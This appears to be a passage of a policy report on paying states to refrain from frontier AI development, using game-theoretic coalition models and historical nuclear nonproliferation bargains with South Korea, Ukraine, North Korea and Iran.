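In Hoel and Schneider's model, each country first decides whether to join a coalition that cuts pollution. Members choose their emissions to suit the whole coalition, while outsiders consider only themselves. Outsiders also face non-environmental penalties, such as disapproval or lost trade, which increase as the coalition grows. Hoel and Schneider then let members pay outsiders to cut emissions too, exactly covering each outsider's loss.

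For any given membership, the payments help everyone, since the members buy cuts that are worth more to them than they cost. But the prospect of payment discourages joining, because a country that leaves stops sharing the cost of the payments and is paid for its own cuts. In an example with 100 countries, the largest stable coalition has 54 members without payments and only three with them. If the ideal outcome were a 60% cut in emissions, the coalition of 54 would lower the total by about 17%, and the coalition of three by less than 2%, even including the cuts it pays outsiders to make. With eight countries or fewer, all of them join with or without payments.

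The numbers come from one convenient set of equations, in which countries differ at most in how much they suffer from staying out. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, instead analyse countries with unequal costs or damages. Hoel and Schneider also assume that each country chooses once and for all, and they expect more cooperation if the game is repeated. But their model favours payments by holding constant the disapproval that outsiders face. They admit that an official payment scheme might make staying out more respectable.

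Plausible entrants could either pay or be paid, because many of them are rich. Suppose the United States, China and four of the eight entrants share the cost of paying the other four $20 billion each. The total is $80 billion, or about $13 billion for each of the six funders. An entrant that stops contributing and asks for payment instead gains about $33 billion. The remaining five funders then have to find $100 billion, or $20 billion each, so the next entrant has even more reason to switch. Once all four have switched, the United States and China pay $80 billion each. The coalition has lost four of its six funders, even though no state wants to build frontier AI any more than before.

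States that fear AI enough to hold back unpaid are the most valuable early members, because they cost nothing and can help pay the others. If only states that refuse to join are offered payment, even these governments have a reason to hesitate. The leaders might therefore do better to secure contributions from the willing states before they publish terms or discuss paying anyone.

### Building in order to be paid

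The models differ on when a state's leverage is greatest, but in each of them a state can gain by becoming more dangerous or less cooperative. In the worked example, doubling an entrant's odds to 10% raises its minimum price from $20 billion to $70 billion. Even spending that leaves the odds unchanged raises the price. An entrant that has spent $15 billion of the $30 billion has only $15 billion left to save by stopping, so its minimum rises to $35 billion, which is enough to recover what it spent. If the spending also improved its odds, the entrant would profit from having started to build before selling its restraint.

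But more capability doesn't always bring a better deal. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, argues that a state bargaining with its nuclear potential needs both a believable threat to build a bomb and a believable promise to stop. Each step towards the bomb strengthens the threat but weakens the promise. He argues that the best time to bargain is when a state first becomes able to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, either of which can supply material for a bomb. After that, further progress helps less and less, because the state has to do more to prove its good intentions and a mature programme is hard to reverse. The generous late deals that Bas and Coe describe are a partial exception, since the threat of immediate attack makes up for the weak promise.

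In AI, the comparable moment might be when a country has a large cluster and a team that has trained a model not far behind the best. A government can shut down the cluster in front of inspectors, but the team will still know how to train models, and copies of the model may be anywhere. This suggests that promises of restraint become harder to believe once the knowledge exists, though hardware controls could partly offset this.

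*Atomic Inducements* (Volpe 2017) proposes that Washington offer generous political, economic and military help to allies that want to keep the option of making their own nuclear fuel, before they build anything they would find hard to give up. Denying them the technology was getting harder, because France, Russia and eventually China could supply it, and Washington had little desire to punish its friends. Volpe thought early offers might work for Saudi Arabia or Jordan but were unlikely to work for Japan or South Korea, whose programmes were already mature.

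Paying early can also save money in the AI example. A state with odds of 3.1% asks for $1 billion, and one with odds of 5% asks for $20 billion. Suppose 20 states are near 3.1% and nobody knows which will go further. Paying all of them now costs $20 billion. If the buyers waited and four of the states reached 5%, paying those four would cost $80 billion. Paying early is cheaper as long as more than one of the 20 would have reached 5%, even though most of the money goes to states that would have dropped out.

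Volpe himself warns of a high risk of moral hazard, meaning that the offer of payment encourages the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. If 60 governments declare an interest in frontier AI as soon as a billion dollars is available to each, the early scheme costs $60 billion and loses most of its advantage. States will also accept the early price only if they don't expect a better offer later. Volpe's case seems to me strongest for a single quiet deal with a state that has just begun to invest, and weakest for a programme that any government can apply to.

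### What a joint programme would change

So far each entrant has bargained alone. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a November 2025 memo, 29 researchers and policy specialists, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, propose that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. They call these countries "AI bridge powers" and claim that a partnership could feasibly reach the frontier and is essential to the countries' sovereignty and security.

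The case for feasibility rests on sharing fixed costs. Running a model costs more as more people use it, but training it costs the same however many countries use it. The memo projects that a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028 and a leading training run $6.6 billion. Together, the members could use Europe's public supercomputers and five planned "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. They could also recruit at home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

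These claims deserve some scepticism. By the memo's own figures for October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. The five gigafactories together would hold about a sixth of the three million chips in Leicht's estimate for a similar coalition. The figure of 87 researchers includes people who left long ago, and many might not want to return. The memo argues that clever methods can partly replace scale, citing DeepSeek and Mistral, but it describes their models as below the frontier. It also says that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment.

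Even so, pooling could turn several states with no realistic chance into one serious entrant. In the eight-partner example, pooling raises each member's price from almost nothing to as much as $187.5 billion. The memo makes part of this point when it describes frontier models as "valuable cards" for members in future negotiations over AI.

How much the members could get depends on whether they negotiate together. Suppose the project needs any six of its eight members. The buyers then have to buy out only three, and the other five are left with a project that can't work and nothing to sell. A member that fears being one of the five would settle for far less than $187.5 billion. If the eight bind themselves to negotiate together, they can hold out for the full $1.5 trillion. A partnership designed to keep Washington from peeling away members one at a time would therefore also make their restraint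 much more expensive.

Plausible entrants may want other things more than money. The main concern in the memo is that foreign suppliers can restrict access to their models, withhold the best ones or use customers' data. Guaranteed access would address much of that. But according to the memo, leading states will probably have little incentive to spread their most advanced systems, and a state that has given up its programme has no way to punish a broken promise. It might reasonably ask for something it could keep, such as chips on its own soil, even though these would make it easier to restart the programme.

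### Programmes that exist mainly on paper

If more capable states can charge more for restraint, so can states that only appear capable. Governments already have reasons to make their AI programmes sound impressive, such as attracting investors and pleasing voters, and a market for restraint would give them another. They already count planned data centres alongside finished ones, and chips that foreign tenants will use alongside their own.

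A buyer worried about catastrophe may pay even when it suspects a bluff. If avoiding a real entrant is worth $390 billion and the price is $20 billion, paying makes sense whenever the chance that the programme is real exceeds about 5%, even though roughly nineteen in twenty recipients could be bluffing. If the buyer thinks the chance is lower than that, it refuses to pay, and any government that was serious goes ahead. Spaniel describes this kind of failure when he finds that an uncertain buyer's best offer can leave some chance that the other state builds.

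Secrecy may not bring the seller much on its own. Benson and Wen (2012) compared a model in which a government can develop nuclear weapons secretly with one in which inspectors can verify what it does. They found that a government could gain nothing from extortion under secrecy that it couldn't also gain under inspections, and that inspections led to peace without proliferation in most circumstances. Buyers of AI restraint could therefore reasonably require inspection before discussing a price. An honest entrant should lose little by agreeing.

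Working with a programme can also reveal how good it is. Spaniel (2022), in *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining*, offers this as a reason why governments opposed to proliferation give technical help to states that are considering a bomb. The help brings the bomb closer, but it shows the donor how capable the recipient's scientists are, so the donor can adjust its other concessions. A leading state could learn something similar from a joint research project or from helping to run a computing cluster. It would also run the same risk, because enough help may give the recipient the capabilities it had exaggerated.

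### Why nobody can buy the leaders

In the worked example, a leading state's minimum price is $970 billion, which the rest of the world could in theory afford to pay even to both leaders. But that figure assumes the frontier is worth $1 trillion, which looks low when five American companies expected to spend over $700 billion in 2026 alone. It also omits Washington and Beijing's main concern, their position relative to each other. If China stopped and the United States didn't, no sum from Europe or Japan would protect China from the military consequences. Outsiders have little else to offer, since the usual inducements are models and chips that the leaders already have or want to control.

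Each leader can offer the other its own restraint. Suppose $600 billion of the $1 trillion comes from being ahead of the rival. If both stop, each gives up only the remaining $400 billion. In the worked example, global risk falls from 22.2% to 3.9%, so a leader should accept if a catastrophe would cost it more than about $2.2 trillion, a small part of either country's annual output. But if the pause raises each entrant's odds to 20%, the risk falls only to 14.9%, and the threshold rises to about $5.5 trillion.

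Roussel and colleagues reach a more detailed version of this conclusion. They express the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely, and calculate how large that multiple must be before a state prefers to pause. The thresholds below follow from their formulas and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Except where noted in the table, they also assume that the winner takes everything and that the states are fairly sure what superintelligence requires.

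| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Either of two equal states, if losing safely is worth 30% of winning | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Either of two equal states, with twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| A frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning | Any cost | 1.0 |
| A laggard with a 10% chance of winning | 3.7 | 16.8 |

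The two equal states in the first row race if the cost is below 1.6, and both stop regardless if it is above 8.9. In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same, so diplomacy and inspections can help. The last two rows show why agreement is harder between unequal states. At a cost of 2, the frontrunner pauses whatever happens, while the laggard races to overtake it.

The result depends heavily on whether the pause is temporary or permanent. In this model, two states that pause still develop superintelligence eventually, without risk, and one of them wins the prize, so pausing only delays them. If neither state ever developed it, two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest would have to consider a catastrophe more than 5.7 times as bad as the prize is good before stopping was stable, compared with 1.6 times for a temporary pause. A temporary moratorium is therefore much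 easier to justify by self-interest than a permanent ban. Whether the pause removes all the risk matters less. If 5% remained, the threshold would rise only to about 2.0.

Beliefs about risk matter even more. Suppose one of two equal states thinks racing carries a 2% risk of catastrophe rather than 15%, but expects the same gain in speed. It would pause alongside its rival only if catastrophe were at least about 18 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, but most of their evidence consists of experts' statements, polls of Americans, and summits and new institutes from 2023 and 2024. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Public concern in America is also weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

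The model has only two states, though its authors expect that adding more would leave less room for a stable moratorium. The entrants therefore matter to a deal between the leaders, even though they can't replace that deal. Each leader could agree to stop and still worry about a third country catching up. After a halt, odds of 20% would raise the minimum price from $20 billion to $170 billion for each entrant, so it would be cheaper to deal with them beforehand. But an entrant that sees a halt coming has the same reason to wait as a state that expects a generous late offer in Bas and Coe's model. The leaders would probably have to negotiate with the entrants while keeping open the option of continuing to race.

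## What was offered to states that could build nuclear weapons

If states that could build more receive more in return for restraint, past nuclear deals should show that pattern. Four cases are documented well enough to compare: South Korea in the mid-1970s, Ukraine after the Soviet collapse, North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015. The most expensive packages went to North Korea and Iran, which could each have produced enough material for a bomb within months. But Ukraine, which had by far the most warheads on its soil, received one of the less expensive packages, and South Korea stopped mainly because the United States, its protector, threatened to withdraw existing support.

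### South Korea

South Korea was still years from a nuclear weapon when Washington intervened. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified American documents, describes a secret programme that President Park Chung-hee started in the early 1970s. Park reportedly told his scientists to build bombs by 1977. American analysts first thought South Korea could have a bomb by 1980, but the estimate in a January 1975 study was within ten years. South Korea lacked plutonium and was negotiating to buy a French plant that could separate it from spent reactor fuel. When the South Korean ambassador argued that the plant was too small for weapons, an American official replied that it would produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs.

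Park wanted Washington's protection. Burr cites the historian Se Young Jang, who sees President Nixon's 1970 decision to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea as the main catalyst for Park's nuclear programme. South Vietnam's fall in 1975 made American promises look even weaker. Choi (2014), in *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76*, argues that Seoul then used its young programme as a bargaining chip. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* instead argues that Park sought the weapons mostly for political and symbolic reasons. Park's own records may not have survived, so historians may never settle the question.

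Canada applied pressure first, making NPT membership a condition of selling South Korea a power reactor. Seoul ratified the treaty in April 1975. The United States then tried to stop the French plant. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* describes a plan to ask Seoul to drop the plant, warn that it endangered American nuclear assistance, and offer some support in return. Seoul refused but offered to let American inspectors visit the plant. According to a cable in the National Security Archive, Washington rejected that offer and prepared to warn that it would withdraw a request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, an American-built reactor. Another cable shows that American diplomats also meant to present cancellation as vital to the whole relationship. France did not object, provided that someone covered the French contractor's termination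 costs.

Park ended the French talks in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December, under immense American pressure, according to the Nautilus Institute's summary of a CIA report. Kori-2 and the Canadian reactor both started up in 1983. President Carter planned to withdraw the remaining American ground troops but shelved most of the plan in 1979. The restraint mostly held, but in 2004 Seoul admitted that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000 without telling inspectors. By 2017, South Korean sources that Burr cites thought the country could make a testable device in six to nine months.

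Very little of what the United States offered South Korea was payment. South Korea already expected the credits, so Washington gave up almost nothing by threatening to withhold them, unless it had to carry out the threat. The method depended on how much South Korea had to lose. It relied on the United States for its defence, its export markets and its reactors, and few states rely on another country for all three.

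### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined, along with a larger number of short-range weapons. Moscow held the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers had built some of the missiles and might have found a way around the controls, but estimates of the time needed ranged from months to years. Ukraine had no plant for making weapons material, and its warheads needed servicing that Russia normally provided.

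Ukraine had also gone partway toward giving up the weapons before anyone offered it anything. Its declaration of sovereignty in July 1990, four years after the Chernobyl accident, promised not to accept, make or acquire nuclear arms. The short-range weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992, and that month the government promised to join the NPT. As relations with Russia soured, parliament became less willing to disarm. In November 1993 it attached conditions to an arms-control treaty, asking for security guarantees, compensation for the material in the warheads and foreign money to dismantle the missiles.

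In January 1994, Ukraine agreed to send all its warheads to Russia. In exchange, Russia would return uranium as fuel for Ukrainian power stations and write off some energy debts, and the United States would help pay for dismantling. In March, President Clinton raised the American pledge to $700 million, half for disarmament and half for the economy. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine had wanted a guarantee but received "assurances", which did not commit anyone to defend it.

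The last warhead left Ukraine in June 1996, and Ukraine received the fuel and much of the money it had been promised. Other states could deliver these while the warheads were leaving, but the promise to respect Ukraine's borders had to hold after Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. Russia broke that promise when it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

Spaniel uses both Ukraine and South Korea as case studies of concessions for not building nuclear weapons, but this stretches a single model to cover two rather different bargains. South Korea could only threaten to start producing plutonium, whereas Ukraine could refuse to hand over finished weapons, though it would have struggled to use or maintain them.

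### North Korea

By 1994 North Korea had a small working reactor at Yongbyon, a plant for separating plutonium and two much larger reactors under construction. American intelligence thought the country might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. That spring its engineers unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods, which contained enough for roughly five more. The larger reactors, once finished, could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

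North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. It wanted power reactors, better relations with Washington and a promise that the United States wouldn't attack. The Clinton administration sought UN sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon, knowing that North Korean artillery could hit Seoul in response. Former President Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October.

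North Korea froze its reactors and its plutonium plant under inspection and agreed to dismantle them later. In return, an international consortium would build it two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003 and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first one was running. The reactors would cost about $4.6 billion, and South Korea and Japan would pay most of it. Washington also promised to relax trade restrictions, move towards normal relations and give a formal assurance against nuclear attack.

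Republicans won control of Congress three weeks after the signing, and many of them disliked the deal. Oil shipments often came late, and most American sanctions stayed until 2000. The consortium didn't pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. By then North Korea had been secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, a second route to the bomb. American officials confronted it that October, and the arrangement collapsed within months. The consortium stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and left the NPT. It tested a bomb in 2006, the year the consortium abandoned the new reactors with about a third of the work done.

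The freeze held for eight years at the sites it covered, and the two large reactors never ran. That was a real gain for a few hundred million dollars of American oil and about $1.5 billion of unfinished construction. Reardon (2010), in *Nuclear Bargaining*, counts the deal as a success for inducements, though he has to answer the objections that the deal won no real concessions and that threats made it possible. The first objection seems too strong, but the second is hard to dismiss because the strike plans and the offer came in the same few months.

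### Iran

Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, when it signed the nuclear deal of July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. American officials thought it needed two or three months to make enough material for one bomb. Iran wanted an end to sanctions and acceptance that it could go on enriching.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and stopped enriching beyond 3.67%. Weapons need about 90%. These limits raised the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb to about a year. In return, the other side lifted the sanctions aimed at the nuclear programme and unfroze Iranian assets abroad. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could use about $50 billion of those assets.

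Sanctions relief lasted from January 2016 until May 2018, when President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions, although inspectors kept reporting that Iran was observing the main limits. Iran waited a year before exceeding them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites for twelve days. The inspectors' last estimate of the 60% stockpile, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the first day of the bombing, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs.

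A second war began on 28 February 2026, and its first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. In June, Iran and the United States agreed on a memorandum. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium, and Washington would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. AFP's *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal* (2026) also mentions a planned $300 billion reconstruction fund. Iran's foreign minister says fighting resumed 15 days after the ceasefire, and he asks what an agreement is worth if war can follow it so soon.

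By mid-November 2026, Iran still hadn't let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and the inspectors didn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the first attack, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). American and Iranian forces were still exchanging strikes that week, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

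Reports of the current offer conflict. *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) says Washington had accepted enrichment up to 3.67%, the 2015 limit, and would release $6–9 billion of frozen funds and lift its naval blockade. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* says the United States was still demanding a written promise not to resume enrichment at all. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources cited by the same Saudi broadcaster.

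Iran is meanwhile bargaining over inspections. It says inspectors can return to the damaged sites only when the war has ended for good and Washington has met Iran's conditions. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that these include sanctions relief and the release of frozen assets. The United States and three European governments reply that no state can suspend its NPT inspections on its own, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Iran, Russia and China say the attacks have made normal inspections impossible. Whoever is right, other governments may now have to make concessions to get access that Iran already owed them under the treaty.

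### What an ordinary member gets

Hardly any NPT member has ever had a negotiation like these. Senegal joined in 1970, never had a weapons programme, and received no threats or special offers about one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has given it ordinary help, such as breeding and releasing sterilised tsetse flies to clear the insect from farmland near Dakar. The agency's main fund for such work was around €90 million a year in the early 2020s, spread over roughly 150 countries and territories, or about €600,000 each. By comparison, the United States spent an average of around $50 million a year on oil for North Korea.

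The agency also gives this help to countries outside the NPT, such as Pakistan. Senegal would probably have got the same help with its flies without promising anything, so its case is a poor example of aid given in exchange for restraint.

| State | What it could do | Offers and threats | What it received | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1974–76 | Build a bomb within several years, if it got the French plant | Threat to withdraw $249 million in credits and harm the alliance; two foreign reactors; research cooperation | The reactors and continued protection | No bomb; small secret experiments in 1982 and 2000 |
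| Ukraine, 1991–94 | Keep about 1,900 strategic warheads without the launch codes | Reactor fuel, debt relief, $700 million in American aid, written assurances | The fuel and much of the aid; Russia broke its assurances | Last warhead left in 1996; Russian attacks in 2014 and 2022 |
| North Korea, 1994 | Separate plutonium for about five bombs within months | Two reactors worth $4.6 billion, oil, better relations; threat of sanctions and air strikes | Most of the oil, often late; a third of the work on the reactors | Eight-year freeze, secret enrichment, first test in 2006 |
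| Iran, 2015 | Produce material for one bomb in two to three months | Sanctions relief, about $50 billion in usable assets, limited enrichment | Relief for just over two years | Kept the main limits until 2019; wars in 2025 and 2026; no settlement by November 2026 |
| Senegal (ordinary member) | No weapons capability | Routine civilian assistance | Routine civilian assistance | No programme |

### Whether capability set the price

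The table's entries for South Korea, North Korea and Iran support the idea that states closer to the bomb get more. The gap is just as wide relative to the size of each economy. The South Korean credits and the American aid to Ukraine were each worth roughly 1% of the recipient's annual output. The reactors promised to North Korea were worth perhaps a fifth of its annual output, and Iran's usable assets about an eighth, though that money already belonged to Iran.

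Iran's earlier talks allow a better comparison because they involve the same country. In 2005, with only a small pilot plant, Iran proposed to start with 3,000 centrifuges under inspection. The European negotiators wanted it to give up enrichment altogether, and the talks failed. In 2015, with 19,000 centrifuges installed, Iran got permission to keep about 5,000 running. A government that watched this could reasonably conclude that building centrifuges had won Iran better terms, but the building had also brought on sanctions, which had cost Iran a great deal by then. Much of what Iran received in 2015 was relief from sanctions that it would have avoided by accepting the European terms.

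Since then, more capability hasn't always brought a better offer. In 2007, after its first nuclear test, North Korea agreed to disable Yongbyon for up to a million tonnes of oil or its equivalent, much less than the two reactors it had been promised before the test. If the latest reports are right, Iran would now get back far less money than it did in 2015, though it now has uranium enriched to 60% and had no uranium enriched that far in 2015. These offers aren't strictly comparable. The 2007 deal covered less, and any settlement with Iran now would also have to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and end a war, so no one can tell how much of the offer would be for the uranium.

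Ukraine is the clearest exception. Its warheads gave it a strong claim to attention, but its threat to keep them was weak, because taking control of them would have been slow and expensive and would have antagonised both Russia and the West. The asking-price formula can explain this if Ukraine expected to gain little from keeping them. But with only four cases and no way to measure what each government expected, the formula could probably explain almost any set of prices.

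South Korea differed from the others in its dependence on its American alliance at least as much as in its lack of plutonium. North Korea and Iran had little American trade or protection to lose, so Washington had to offer them something new or lift a penalty. Britain and Japan, as possible AI entrants, would be closer to South Korea's position. A government that used the offer to Iran as a guide might offer them far too much. It might also overlook the risk of pressuring an ally, since Park became interested in the bomb because he doubted the United States.

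North Korea's artillery made a strike on Yongbyon much more dangerous, which helped its bargaining position before it had tested a bomb. Iran had no comparable protection, and in 2025 its enemies chose bombing over a new deal. As in Spaniel's model, a state can win large concessions only if attacking it is unattractive, and that often has little to do with how advanced its programme is.

Domestic politics strongly influenced whether the deals lasted. The hostile Congress in 1994 and the new American president in 2018 had nothing to do with the other side's capability. In Ukraine, memories of Chernobyl and a collapsing economy made the weapons easier to give up. A state selling AI restraint would have to consider both what the buyer offers and whether the buyer's next government will honor the deal.

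### What larger samples add

These four cases can't show how often inducements work. They are well known because the bargaining was public or recorded in diplomatic cables, so they exclude governments that lost interest on their own and those that other states never approached. South Africa, for instance, dismantled six finished bombs around 1990 without trading them for anything.

Reardon's sample has the same weakness. He studied North Korea, South Korea and Libya, and found that inducements worked in all three while sanctions worked only in South Korea. Against North Korea and Libya, both adversaries of the United States, threats and sanctions led to escalation. He concludes that punishments can work on allies but are much less effective than inducements against adversaries. South Korea's history fits this conclusion well, but it is hardly a separate test because South Korea is one of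 his three cases.

In *Deproliferation Dynamics*, Mehta (2014) examined all nuclear weapons activity from 1945 to 2007. Nearly three times as many states gave up their programmes as kept them. Political and military rewards were associated with a higher chance of giving up, whereas economic sanctions and military force may have lowered it.

Mehta's theory also suggests a reason to be cautious about these results. In her model, states that value the bomb less are more likely to accept rewards, and states that value it more are more likely to face threats. This is adverse selection again, now among states that had started a programme, and it would make rewards look more effective than they are and sanctions look less effective than they are. The statistics may still reflect a real effect, but they probably exaggerate how much a reward would influence a state like North Korea.

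In her later book, *Delaying Doomsday* (2020), Mehta argues that rewards and sanctions work best together, backed by the threat of force. A chapter on the *Theory of Nuclear Reversal* adds that a change of leader and a state's relationship with Washington affect the odds. Vivek Thangam, reviewing the book for Air University Press, objects that it codes sanctions only as present or absent, so a travel ban on a few officials counts the same as cutting off a whole industry. He also points out that fear of attack is one reason states want the bomb, a complication the book doesn't resolve.

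In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics followed weapons-seeking states year by year from 1945 to 2012 and checked whether they added or closed enrichment and plutonium plants in the year after other governments rewarded or punished them. States with a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement closed some capacity in 12% of years, against 5% for states without one. With other policies held constant, such an agreement multiplied the odds of a closure by about 1.8. Military disputes multiplied the odds of a closure by 2.8 but also nearly doubled the odds of an expansion. Nuclear sanctions and foreign aid had no statistically significant effect on closure or expansion.

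Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works better than one-off payments because it reassures the other side as well as rewarding it. If so, ongoing access to AI models might do more to secure restraint than a one-off payment. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. By the paper's own counts, at least 32 of the 77 closures in the raw comparison happened in the United States, Russia, Britain, France or China. Those countries already had the bomb and sometimes closed old plants that they no longer needed. They have also signed many cooperation agreements, so agreements and closures could be correlated even if no agreement ever persuaded a country to stop.

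The measure also misses some of the most important cases. It counts a closed plant as a step back from building a bomb even if the government still wants one, so the bombing of Iran's plants in 2025 would look like progress, although inspectors then lost track of the uranium. Ukraine gave up about 1,900 strategic warheads but has no years of roll-back in the data, because it had no enrichment or plutonium plant to close.

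## A cheap treaty for most states and separate bargains for a few

In the worked example, paying every state what an entrant wants costs $3.16 trillion, while paying each state its own price costs about $161.5 billion. But paying individual prices means negotiating 158 separate deals, 150 of them with states that ask for only $10 million each, and every deal takes diplomats, lawyers and sometimes a vote in parliament. It would be cheaper to offer those 150 states a general treaty and negotiate separately with the few that want more.

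Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, argues that nuclear diplomacy already works this way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty alone was enough for states with little to give up. States with more to give up also got private deals, such as a promise of military protection. The nuclear powers left out the states that wanted too much and punished them for staying out.

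### Who gets the treaty, a deal or sanctions

Verdier models the nuclear powers as a single buyer and the other states as pairs of local rivals, such as Brazil and Argentina. A state gains *z* if it alone has the bomb and loses *z* if only its rival does. Building the bomb costs *c*. Whatever the rival does, a state that stays unarmed gives up *z* − *c*, so without outside help both build.

The buyer can pay members, penalise outsiders and penalise members it catches cheating. A state joins if the payment plus the penalty it avoids is at least *z* − *c*. If an AI entrant asks for $20 billion, a $15 billion penalty on outsiders would cut the necessary payment to $5 billion. Paying all eight entrants would then cost $40 billion instead of $160 billion.

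However, a member that receives less has less to lose by cheating. If half of cheats escape detection, the penalty for those caught must be at least $20 billion to deter a state that receives $20 billion, and at least $35 billion to deter one that receives $5 billion. If nine in ten escape, the minimum penalties rise to $180 billion and $195 billion. Verdier takes the size of the penalty on outsiders as given, and assumes that making a threat believable costs the buyer something.

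The choice between the treaty and a private deal depends on the cost of negotiating. Suppose a treaty has 150 members, and one more state would join if the common payment rose by $1 million. Existing members would get the increase too, so attracting that state would cost about $150 million. A private deal is better if negotiating it costs the buyer less than that. Verdier calls the money that members receive above their own price the "agent surplus".

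The buyer stops making private deals when a state's price plus the cost of negotiating is more than its restraint is worth. In making this comparison, the buyer also considers what it would cost to sanction the state instead.

Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco were among the countries that ratified quickly on the treaty's terms alone. Verdier includes Sweden in this group, although it had a weapons programme until 1972. Sweden's prime minister told the United States in 1963 that his country could build a bomb quickly, but that the decision would depend on whether West Germany did. Evidently, even a capable state can accept a treaty on its terms alone if the treaty also restrains the neighbour it fears.

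Japan, Australia and the members of NATO were in the middle group because they had American protection as well as the treaty. India is the clearest case of a state that wanted too much. It asked the nuclear powers to disarm, which would have weakened the protection that kept the middle group from building nuclear weapons. An AI entrant that asked the leaders to give up their frontier models would pose a similar problem, because access to those models is part of what the leaders can offer everyone else.

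### How quickly countries ratified

Verdier tested part of the theory on the dates when countries ratified the NPT. His data exclude the five recognised nuclear powers. All but the last of the estimates below come from a version with 157 countries, 151 of which ratified. They show how each characteristic changed the rate at which countries still outside the treaty joined it.

| Characteristic | Change in the rate of joining |
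|---|---|
| Long-running rivalry (at least six militarised disputes in twenty years) | −41% |
| American or Soviet defence guarantee, outside Latin America's Rio Pact | +71% |
| Income per person one standard deviation above average | −35% |
| Population one standard deviation above average | −23% |
| American aid per person one standard deviation above average | +4% |
| The years 1977–91 (separate estimate) | −50% |

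As the theory predicts, states with dangerous rivals joined more slowly, and so did rich and populous states, which could more easily afford a bomb. States with a superpower's security guarantee joined faster. But the effects of rivalries and guarantees became statistically significant only after Verdier allowed for the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries. His figures imply that the pact's members joined about a quarter more slowly than countries with no guarantee. He has no ready explanation beyond Latin America's "love-hate relation" with Washington.

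The guarantees may not have been offered in exchange for signing, either. NATO was already nineteen years old when the NPT opened for signature. Its members may have joined the treaty quickly because they felt safe without a bomb, whether or not the guarantees were designed to secure their restraint. Verdier acknowledges that testing his prediction about negotiating costs would require comparing several treaties.

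The slow years from 1977 to 1991 are a more useful comparison for AI. The countries that exported nuclear technology had formed a group to control sales, but they disagreed over enrichment and reprocessing plants, which France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to build and the United States, Canada and Australia wanted to restrict. The group didn't meet for thirteen years. Verdier argues that states outside the treaty no longer had much to fear. The United States also became more lenient towards Pakistan after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and gave it full military aid until 1990.

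In the model, a buyer that finds sanctions more expensive would pay more states to join. Verdier attributes the slowdown to the superpowers not doing this. The estimate also reflects anything else that changed in those years, and by 1977 many of the states most eager to join had already done so. Still, a penalty on outsiders seems unlikely to work while a major supplier is selling to them.

### Why large treaties often achieve little

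Even a well-designed set of deals needs members that stay and buyers that keep paying, and no world government can force them to. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that agreements without an outside enforcer can do little when many countries share the resource being protected.

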